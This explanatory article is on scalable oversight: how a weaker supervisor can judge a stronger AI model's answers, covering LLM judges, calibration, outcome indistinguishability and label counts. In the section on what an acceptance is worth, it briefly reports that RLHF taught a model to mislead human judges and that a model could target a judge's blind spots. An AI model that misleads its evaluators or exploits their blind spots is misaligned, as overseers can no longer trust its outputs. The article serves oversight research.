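# How far a limited supervisor can verify the outputs of a stronger AI model

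## The supervisor's problem: deciding without a full check

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge a stronger AI system. The supervisor may be a person, an institution or a less capable model, and it may be short of time, skill or computing power. In each case, it has to accept or reject more work than it can check.

Suppose a model returns 1,000 long answers and the supervisor can fully check 50 of them. The supervisor must either judge the other 950 by a method that takes less work, such as a quick reading or a second model's evaluation, or leave them unused.

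Mathematicians faced roughly this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts largely written by an unreleased model. The company withdrew three of them the next day over one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two needed. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos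 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A reader who shares that expectation may still not know whether the proof in a particular manuscript without a Lean version contains such an error.

### Three questions that look like one

Fifty full checks are much more useful for estimating how often the model is right than for deciding whether each answer is right. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain about five of them, which suggests an error rate near 10 per cent. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of checks. The remaining 950 answers still contain about 95 errors, and the supervisor can't tell from the sample which answers they are.

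The supervisor's own confidence may also be unjustified. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the claims to which they assign 80 per cent are true. If the supervisor assigns 99 per cent to each of the 950 unchecked answers and 855 turn out right, most of its beliefs are true but it is badly overconfident. It should have expected nine or ten errors, and there were 95.

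If it had assigned 90 per cent to every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not have helped in choosing among them. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automatic checkers in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A checker that always outputs the overall share of correct answers is calibrated but gives no information about any particular answer. It lacks what they call "sharpness", a tendency to give scores close to 0 or 1.

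### Two ways for a verdict to fail

A judge is a person or model that accepts or rejects a single answer on the supervisor's behalf. False acceptance means that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and false rejection means that it rejects a right one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which can be very different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

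Measuring either rate requires ground-truth labels, which are verdicts known to be right. The supervisor gets them by checking an answer in full or waiting for the outcome. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines some substitutes for labels, including statistics of a judge's internal consistency. These statistics do not rank judges by accuracy, because errors that cluster together can raise the consistency score. The supervisor still needs labels to find out how often a judge errs and in which direction.

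Even a well-measured error rate is an average over the wrong answers in the sample. A model that found the kinds of mistake a judge overlooks could raise the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers far above that average. Computer scientists use a stricter standard, called soundness, for interactive proofs, in which a strong but untrusted prover makes a claim and a weak verifier checks it. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover defends it honestly.

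*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that claims its conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the list has $J$ entries and the schedule has a clash, the check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$. This is a weak check for a long list, but its strength does not depend on how the model behaves or how cleverly it argues. The organiser may still misread a time, so the paper's guarantees include a separate error term for such mistakes.

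In this literature, an oracle is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. Theorists use it to represent a database or human judgment. Kiyani and colleagues treat both kinds of checking as oracles. One takes a lot of effort and returns "correct" or "incorrect", while the other takes little effort and returns a score between 0 and 1. The supervisor with 1,000 answers can query the first oracle 50 times. Modelling a person as an oracle makes the person's answer the standard of correctness. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a truth outside the conversation that neither the person nor the model can look up.

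### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes much less ability than finding it, so a limited supervisor can still verify some of a stronger model's answers. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A hard sudoku can take an evening to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verification asymmetry" for this gap.

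For some tasks, the gap between checking an answer and producing one can be stated formally. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) places checking long logical deductions in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Checking is therefore feasible for a fixed-depth transformer (the architecture behind most language models). Producing the deduction is P-hard or NL-hard, and most complexity theorists believe such circuits can't solve problems that hard, though nobody has proved it.

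The checker does not have to be stronger than the producer, or even a different model. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking the results of long tasks, lists reasons why a model can catch errors in its own work. The model can focus on one claim instead of the whole task, compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, and look up a source or redo a calculation that the first attempt skipped. These methods do not help when every attempt overlooks the same necessary claim, or when the available evidence cannot settle the question.

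*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models check solutions better than they write them, using difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and human annotators labelled each step as correct or incorrect. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. The comparison therefore shows that the models did better than if they had approved everything, but it does not show how many errors they caught.

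### When checking is hard

Accepting a proof means vouching for every step, and one wrong step is enough to invalidate it. If one step in 500 is wrong, a reader who checks 50 at random has a one in ten chance of finding it. The sign error of October 2026 was a flaw of this kind. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of attempts at research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts are scarce, and the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025 of proofs at the level of a school olympiad, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

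By late 2026 the proofs had grown much longer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, which OpenAI was withholding while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before deciding.

A computer can check a proof line by line if someone translates it into Lean, but the supervisor then has to check whether the Lean code and the written proof make the same argument. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thought the code reflected a solution to the problem, so the machine check was probably good evidence for the theorem but poor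 evidence for the paper's argument.

Forecasts are also hard to check because the supervisor learns whether they were right only when the outcome is known, which is too late for the decision they were meant to inform. For example, nobody can confirm today that a bridge will need repair within ten years, however closely they read the engineer's report. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, from oversight, which often works afterwards by detecting and repairing them. Knowing the outcome can still help with oversight of the model, and perhaps with control over its next forecast.

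When a supervisor judges quality, the correct label may itself be unclear. Infobae reports that one mathematician called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI garbage", while another found that those he had looked at were better than usual at citing other authors' work. Both could be right, and even a full check would not produce a single verdict. The formal results mostly exclude such cases. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to statements with a definite truth value, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human graders agree or have a fixed rule for resolving disputes.

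### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose each of the 1,000 answers is either right or wrong, and the supervisor uses a judge who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. How much should the supervisor trust an answer the judge accepts?

The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the judge accepts 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 96 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If the model gets only 500 right, the same judge accepts 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones, and the figure falls to 75 per cent.

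| Share of the model's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Chance that a rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 30 | 96% | 56% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.6% |

Write $\theta$ for the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ for the judge's acceptance rate on right answers and $f$ for its false acceptance rate. Then

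$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\theta a}{\theta a + (1-\theta) f}.$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $a/f$, which is 3 here, so odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, and even odds become 3 to 1. A supervisor who knows only the judge's record knows this multiplier but not the odds before the judge's verdict. The last column of the table also shows that when the model is good, more than half of the answers this judge rejects are right, so discarding them all would waste a lot of sound work.

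The denominator of the formula is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same expression to show why that share is a biased estimate of the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues work through a judge with these same error rates. It accepts 84 per cent of the answers when 90 per cent are right, and 60 per cent when half are right. Its acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of models that are less than 75 per cent accurate and understates it for those above. If the supervisor knows $a$ and $f$, it can correct the bias, in the first case by calculating $(0.84 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.90$. But the supervisor again needs ground-truth labels to know $a$ and $f$.

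The table generously assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the model changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having 14 open models and GPT-4o each solve and judge problems with objective answers. As the solvers grew stronger, the judges became substantially worse at rejecting wrong answers and only slightly more likely to accept right ones. These models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, but the same effect is plausible in much stronger models, since their remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. If $f$ doubles to 60 per cent in the first row, an accepted answer is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the model alone, so the judge adds very little.

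Training can have the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. People accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on a reward that imitated human approval, and 65.1 per cent afterwards. The model had barely improved at the task. People also grew more confident in these mistaken verdicts, but the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting that they were unsure, and the researchers warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. An error rate that the supervisor measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

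### What the supervisor can buy

A supervisor with more money or time can improve its position in several ways, and the simplest is to get more ground-truth labels. It then has to decide which answers to check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if an easily obtained score is calibrated, an optimal policy accepts answers that score above one threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and fully checks those in between. Fifty checks chosen this way improve the individual verdicts more than fifty random checks would. But because they aren't a random sample, their raw error rate is a poor guide to how often the model is right.

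The supervisor can also add rounds of questioning, in which the model defends particular steps or a second model attacks them. It can increase judge effort by using a longer reading, a stronger judge or several judges on the same answer. In the formula, labels help to estimate $\theta$, $a$ and $f$, while questioning and judge effort are meant to lower $f$ without lowering $a$ too much.

Provenance and internal access also supply evidence that the text of an answer may not contain. Provenance is evidence of the output's sources, the steps taken to produce it and the model that produced it. Internal access means access to the model's weights, code, saved states or activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output).

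## What calibration means for an auditor with limited computing power

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be too high or too low for every answer it covers. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about US state capitals, all correctly, and supplies 500 citations to functional analysis papers, 400 of them correct. A supervisor who assigns 90 per cent confidence to all 1,000 answers is calibrated overall, since 900 are right. But that score is ten points too low for the capitals and ten points too high for the citations. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) use this pair of topics in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* to argue that calibration on average is too weak a guarantee for language models.

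The obvious repair is to require calibration on each topic separately. But topics can be split further, for example citations by decade and then by journal, until each group contains only one answer. An answer is either right or wrong, so the only calibrated score for a group of one is 0 or 1, and a supervisor who could assign those scores would not need probabilities. The splitting has to stop somewhere, and one proposal from theoretical computer science is to require calibration only on groups whose membership the auditor can compute.

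### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same difficulty in medicine and lending. It is unclear what a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years means for a patient who will live through those years only once. The paper judges a predictor by comparing real outcomes with outcomes simulated from its predictions. For a patient given a 70 per cent chance, the simulated outcome is the toss of a coin that lands on "survived" 70 per cent of the time, and every other patient gets a coin weighted by their own prediction. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of auditors if none of them can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

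Let $i$ be a randomly drawn case and $o^*_i$ its real outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictor assigns it the probability $\tilde p_i$, and the simulated outcome $\tilde o_i$ equals 1 with that probability. A distinguisher $A$ is a test that takes a case and an outcome, perhaps with some access to the predictor, and outputs 1 or 0. For a class $\mathcal{A}$ of such tests and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the predictor satisfies $(\mathcal{A}, \varepsilon)$-OI if, for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

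$$\Big|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i; \tilde p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i; \tilde p) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The auditor checks whether a test outputs 1 more often on one kind of data than on the other. An output of 1 doesn't itself mean "pass" or "fail". For example, one test outputs 1 when an answer concerns a state capital and is right. It outputs 1 for 50 per cent of the 1,000 answers on the real outcomes above, and for 45 per cent on outcomes simulated from the flat 90 per cent score. The gap is 0.05, so the flat score fails this test if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and passes it if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

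### An error that no efficient test can find

Dwork and colleagues consider a setting in which half of all cases are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail. If the two kinds are easy to tell apart, a predictor can learn to output 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. But if no efficient observer can guess a case's kind much better than by tossing a coin, a predictor that outputs 1/2 for every case passes every efficient test.

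This is because a test that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones could also be used to guess outcomes. An auditor could run the test twice on each case, once with "success" as the outcome and once with "failure". If the test output 1 for only one of them, the auditor would guess that outcome, and otherwise would toss a coin. If the test output 1 more often for real outcomes than for simulated ones, by a gap of 0.1, these guesses would be right 60 per cent of the time, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can do much better than 50 per cent.

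For example, suppose each case is an encrypted message containing a single bit, and the outcome is that bit. Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently guess the bit without the key, so an auditor with limited computing power and no key can't refute a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to every case. An auditor who has the key, or enough computing power to break the cipher, can decrypt each message and output 1 when the decrypted bit matches the outcome. This auditor outputs 1 every time on real data and half the time on simulated data, and the gap of 0.5 refutes the predictor.

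Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that outcome indistinguishability (OI) does not require predictions to be close to the real probabilities, so a predictor can be wrong in ways that no efficient inspection reveals. If a supervisor gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being right, that may be the best estimate it could make with its own resources. Each prediction is still off by 1/2, because every answer is either right or wrong, and a stronger auditor could sort the answers without error.

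The paper also covers a stricter standard, in which the auditor compares the predictions with the real probabilities. If nearly all of those probabilities are 0 or 1, passing a single simple test requires predictions close to them. In the encryption example, passing would require breaking the cipher. The auditor would also need to know the real probabilities, but only outcomes can be observed.

More information, like more computing power, can help an auditor find errors. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether someone will repay a loan. If the auditor later obtains repayment histories, it can run new tests, and a predictor that passed all the old ones may fail. Its owner can then adjust the predictor without starting over.

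### The medical board's four levels of access

An audit's strength also depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. In the paper's main example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives patient files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's predictions, and the program satisfies OI if the board can't tell which.

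With *no access*, the board sees only the file and the outcome. With *sample access*, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient. With *oracle access*, the board can query the program freely, so after reading a file it can ask for predictions about similar patients outside the sample. With *code access*, the board has the program itself, and can both run it and study how it works.

No access corresponds to a condition called multi-accuracy. Choose a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups of patients, such as women over 60 or smokers with diabetes. Multi-accuracy requires that in every group $S$ the average prediction be within $\alpha$ of the average real probability $p^*_i$:

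$$\Big|\mathbb{E}[p^*_i \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde p_i \mid i \in S]\Big| \le \alpha.$$

The board can check this without seeing any predictions by using a test that outputs 1 when a patient belongs to $S$ and survived. The gap on that test equals the error within the group multiplied by the group's share of all patients. If the smallest group contains a tenth of the patients, keeping its error within ten percentage points requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

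A multi-accurate program can still treat similar patients very differently. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival and the program randomly assigns each a prediction of 1 or 0. The average prediction would be about right in every group simple enough for the board to define. But a board that saw the predictions would notice at once that only half of the patients with a prediction of 1 survived.

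Multi-calibration excludes such a program. For every group $S$ and every value $v$ that the program assigns often enough within it,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}[p^*_i \mid \tilde p_i = v,\ i \in S] - v\Big| \le \alpha.$$

If the program gives some smokers with diabetes a 70 per cent chance of survival, about 70 per cent of them must survive. The same must hold for the other groups and values. The definition exempts rarely used values, which together cover at most a share $\alpha$ of any group.

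Dwork and colleagues proved that multi-calibration and sample-access OI can each guarantee the other, with groups that take about as much computation to recognise as the tests take to run. However, converting one guarantee into the other loses precision. For a program that rounds its predictions to ten values, their proof requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 to guarantee multi-calibration within ten points for groups of at least a tenth of the patients, compared with 0.01 for multi-accuracy.

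### What it takes to survive each audit

The same procedure produces a predictor for each of the four levels. It starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and looks for a test in the class whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. When it finds one, it shifts the predictions in the direction the test indicates and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared distance from the real probabilities by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the procedure stops after at most 33 shifts, however complicated the process that generates the outcomes is.

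The levels differ in how large the finished predictor has to be. Dwork and colleagues measure its size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the prediction. In the table, $s$ is the number of gates in the largest test, $q$ is the number of queries a test may make, and $d$ is the number of bits in a patient's file.

| The board's access | Size that suffices | With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
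|---|---|---|
| None, or predictions on sampled patients | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ | about $100s$ |
| Up to $q$ free queries | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $s \cdot q^{100}$, up to a constant in the exponent |
| Full code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ | $d$ to a power of about $2^{100}$, again up to a constant |

With ten queries, the middle row comes to $10^{100}$ times $s$. A smaller constant in the exponent would reduce this greatly, but the predictor would still be impractically large. Each shift multiplies its size by about $2q + 1$, or 21, so 33 shifts multiply it by more than $10^{43}$. The size grows this fast because adding a test that queries the current predictor to the next one requires the circuit to include a copy of the current predictor for each query, and those copies contain copies of their own.

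These sizes are upper bounds, so a cleverer construction might need far fewer gates. Dwork and colleagues showed that such savings are limited if certain problems are as hard as they seem. One of their proofs concerns cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The fastest known methods for counting cliques of $k$ points in a network of $n$ points take time that grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. If no method is much faster, there are cases and tests for which any predictor with oracle-access OI needs about that much time too. The tests run in roughly $n^3$ steps, however large $k$ is.

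Quick tests can be this demanding because the board can use the program's easier answers to check its harder ones. For example, the board can count the triangles in a network of friends by adding up the number of friendships among each person's friends and dividing by three. It can count groups of four mutual friends from triangles in the same way, and groups of five from groups of four. A board that could never count large groups unaided can therefore check the program's counts one level at a time, leaving the harder computation to the program. Because the program's answers only have to be right most of the time, the tests also include related questions to correct for occasional errors.

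A second proof needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory take too long to solve, even with random choices. It shows that no polynomial-time predictor can pass certain polynomial-time tests that use queries. But it uses a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and the process that generates the real outcomes may take exponential time to simulate. Both results carry over to code access, because a board that has the code can answer its own queries.

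With the same computing power, an auditor who may query a predictor can run much stronger tests than one who sees only its past predictions. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have at least query access, and they mention the risk scores that American courts use. The extra power comes from choosing queries in response to the case at hand. A board that must finish its queries before it sees a patient's file, and may keep only a fixed-length summary, can do no more than a board with sample access and tests of the same size.

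This is a sound argument for query access, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary audit would gain. The clique proof uses $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$, which is 1/300 for triangles, so it establishes nothing for a tolerance of 0.1. The exponent in its lower bound grows like $1/\varepsilon$, while the exponent in the construction grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The cases are also artificial, chosen so that each level helps to check the next, and hospital records may not have that structure. These proofs also don't show that code is more useful to an auditor than queries, and other results limit what code can reveal.

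### Confidence that an answer is right

For a supervisor of a language model, a case is a question together with the model's answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. The predictor is whatever method the supervisor uses to assign probabilities. If it assigns a 90 per cent probability that a proof is correct, the real probability is presumably 0 or 1, because the written proof either holds or doesn't. Like the 1/2 in the encryption example, the 90 per cent is a score whose validity depends on the tests someone can run.

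Some of those tests are easy. Sorting answers by language takes almost no computing, and it can show that some models' confidence scores are miscalibrated. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, a model trained mainly on English, was calibrated only for English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language. At the other extreme, a test might rework the whole proof. A score can pass all the easy tests and fail that one, so a claim that the supervisor is calibrated is incomplete without a list of the tests used.

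Detommaso and colleagues tried multi-calibration on four open models that were small even for 2024. Their starting score was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts, or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. They then used labelled answers to adjust the scores until the scores were approximately calibrated within each group.

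This greatly reduced the calibration error within most topics on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The typical gap between score and accuracy fell from about 42 percentage points to 14 in ethics, and from 36 to 9 in law. It rose slightly in the miscellaneous category.

Most of the improvement, however, did not depend on the groups. Simply rescaling all the scores at once reduced the gap in ethics to about 15 points. The best grouped method beat this rescaling on all 16 topics, but often by very little. Most of the error in these models was probably common to all topics, and the groups would have mattered more for a model that was overconfident about citations and underconfident about capitals.

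All these adjustments used answers whose correctness was known. A supervisor can work out the simulated side of the inequality that defines OI on its own, by tossing weighted coins, but it needs ground-truth labels to estimate the other side. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but it grows quickly with precision. In the simplest version of Dwork and colleagues' procedure, which takes a fresh sample after each shift, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Finding a test that the predictor fails can also take a lot of computing, unless the class of tests has some structure that makes the search easier.

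If the supervisor never learns whether a long proof was right, it cannot use that proof to test the score. It might label only the short proofs and those with a Lean version, but a score that passes tests on these could be badly wrong for the rest. Detommaso and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantees hold for prompts like those in the labelled set but fail for prompts designed to defeat the score.

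Labels from hurried readers cause a different problem because they measure only whether the reader approved the answer. A score could perfectly match the approvals that Wen and colleagues recorded for their trained model and still far overstate the probability that an answer is right.

### Decisions and generated text

A supervisor that only has to decide which answers to use may not need a score that passes every test it could run. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds the tests from the losses that decisions incur. One kind of test measures how much acting on the predicted probabilities reduces the supervisor's loss compared with another rule, such as accepting every answer. This reduction must be nearly the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones.

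Suppose that accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of nine units and rejecting a right one causes a loss of one. For answers with a score of 80 per cent, the supervisor expects an average loss of 1.8 units from accepting and 0.8 from rejecting, so it expects to save one unit by rejecting each answer. If 95 per cent of those answers are right, the average loss is only 0.45 units from accepting and 0.95 from rejecting. Rejecting them therefore increases the average loss by half a unit, which the test reveals.

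Later work has extended OI from yes-or-no outcomes to generated text. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, consider a predictor that reads a text so far and assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. The real token then appears, and the predictor moves on to the next one. Their tests are weighted sums of numerical features of the preceding text, with a separate set of weights for each possible next token. After $T$ tokens, the average gap between real and simulated tokens on such a test $h$ is at most

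$$4\,\|h\|\sqrt{G/T},$$

where $\|h\|$ is the size of the test's weights and $G$ is a bound on the squared size of the features. If both equal 1, the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,600 tokens and 0.01 after 160,000.

The bound covers infinitely many tests at once. It holds for any sequence of tokens, even one an adversary chose, so it avoids the weakness that Detommaso and colleagues warn about. But the predictor must receive each outcome after its forecast. This is easy when the outcome is the next token of an existing text, but may be impossible when the outcome is whether a proof is correct.

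Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that training a model to predict single tokens can also make its longer passages resemble the training text. Their proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. If training minimises the error in predicting the next token, no tester below a given size can distinguish $k$ tokens of the model's output from $k$ tokens of the training text with an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

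The argument resembles the procedure of Dwork and colleagues. If a tester could tell the two apart, using it to reweight the model's passages would reduce the prediction error by at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$. So if training a slightly larger network fails to reduce the error by that much, no such tester exists. The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest error, which practical training methods do not guarantee. The network's size grows only polynomially with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

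That long running time may be unavoidable for some texts. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A model has to factor the number to complete the prompt, but a tester only has to multiply the factors to check the answer. A network that always passed this test on very large numbers would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe takes a very long time.

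A model's output can be indistinguishable from the training text and still be false. If every derivation in the training text is correct and a small network can check such derivations, then nearly all of the model's derivations of up to $k$ tokens will be correct too. But if a tenth of the training derivations contain an error that the network can detect, about a tenth of the model's will as well.

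## How many checked answers a reliability claim needs

A supervisor who checks 50 random answers out of 1,000 and finds five errors has measured an error rate of 10 per cent, but a different 50 might have contained two errors or nine. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong (in the previous section the letter meant a tolerance) and $m$ the number of checks. The measured error rate typically misses the true one by about one standard error,

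$$\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/m},$$

and about 95 per cent of the time by less than two. With five errors in 50 checks, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent. Halving the error bar takes four times as many checks. Shrinking it to one point either way would take about 3,500, which only makes sense for a claim about the model's future answers, since this batch has 1,000.

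### When the checks find no errors

If all 50 checked answers are right, the formula gives an error bar of zero, which can't be correct. A better method is to find the error rates that would make such a clean sample unlikely. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of finding no errors in $m$ checks is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is about $3/m$. Fifty clean checks therefore support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 6 per cent, but not a much stronger claim.

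To claim fewer than one error in 1,000 answers, the supervisor needs about 3,000 checks with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. A model with a true error rate of one in 2,000 meets this standard, but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error.

The same arithmetic limits comparisons between models. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, made 64 comparisons between models' published scores on four benchmarks. About 23 per cent of the gaps were too small, or nearly too small, to distinguish from noise. On the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam, for example, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by 0.4 points, while two standard errors came to 0.6. This test is rough because it uses the noise in one score rather than in the difference between two. Models also tend to get the same questions wrong, and these shared mistakes cancel out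 in the difference, so a question-by-question comparison can sometimes distinguish models that this test can't.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts with a few labels

The supervisor may also have a judge that can read all 1,000 answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed.

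The basic idea is to use the judge to find out whether the checked sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose 46 of the 50 checked answers are right, and the judge accepts 88 per cent of the checked answers but only 84 per cent of the others. The checked answers were probably a little easier than the rest, so the supervisor should lower its estimate of 92 per cent. In symbols,

$$\hat\theta = \bar s + \lambda\,(\bar v_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar v_{\text{checked}}),$$

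where $\bar s$ is the share of checked answers that are right, the two $\bar v$ are the judge's acceptance rates, and $\lambda$ is the weight the supervisor gives to the judge. This estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge is, because the judge's bias affects both acceptance rates equally and cancels. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference.

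The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the truth. Write $s$ for the truth about one answer (1 if it is right) and $v$ for the verdict (1 if the judge accepts it). If there are so many unchecked answers that their acceptance rate is practically exact, the only noise comes from the checked ones, and each contributes a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,v) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v).$$

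The variance of $s - \lambda v$ is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(s,v)/\mathrm{Var}(v)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdict $v$ and the truth $s$. So $m$ labels with a judge give the same precision as $m/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without one.

The judge from the first section accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, $\rho^2$ is about 0.24. With 950 unchecked answers, the best weight $\lambda$ is about 0.38, which lowers the estimate in the example from 92 to 90.5 per cent and makes the 50 labels as informative as about 65 would be without the judge. If the supervisor trusted the judge fully, by setting $\lambda$ to 1, the 50 labels would be only as informative as fewer than 40, so the supervisor would do better to ignore the judge.

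Dorner and colleagues prove that no estimate can achieve a larger saving than this if it is right on average, uses yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, and ignores what the individual questions are about.

### Why the saving stops at half

The supervisor most needs help when the model is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. They assume that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time.

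A numerical example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, and the judge gives at least 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if it makes exactly 100 mistakes and all of them are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and everything it accepts is right. The uncertainty about those 200 amounts to a variance of $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$ per answer, averaged over all 10,000, which is about half the 0.0099 without the judge. If some of the 100 mistakes are instead wrong answers that the judge accepts, more uncertainty remains.

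A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. If the judge's error rate is a fraction $r$ of the model's, the number of labels needed falls by at most a factor of $2/r$, so a judge with a tenth of the model's error rate could in principle cut it twentyfold. Such a judge is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

The limit also applies only when the supervisor chooses which answers to label at random. In the example, a supervisor who knew that the judge never accepts a wrong answer could check only the rejected answers and save far more labels. But the supervisor would first have to label accepted answers to establish that the judge accepts almost no wrong ones. By the rule above, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted answers is wrong takes about 3,000 labels.

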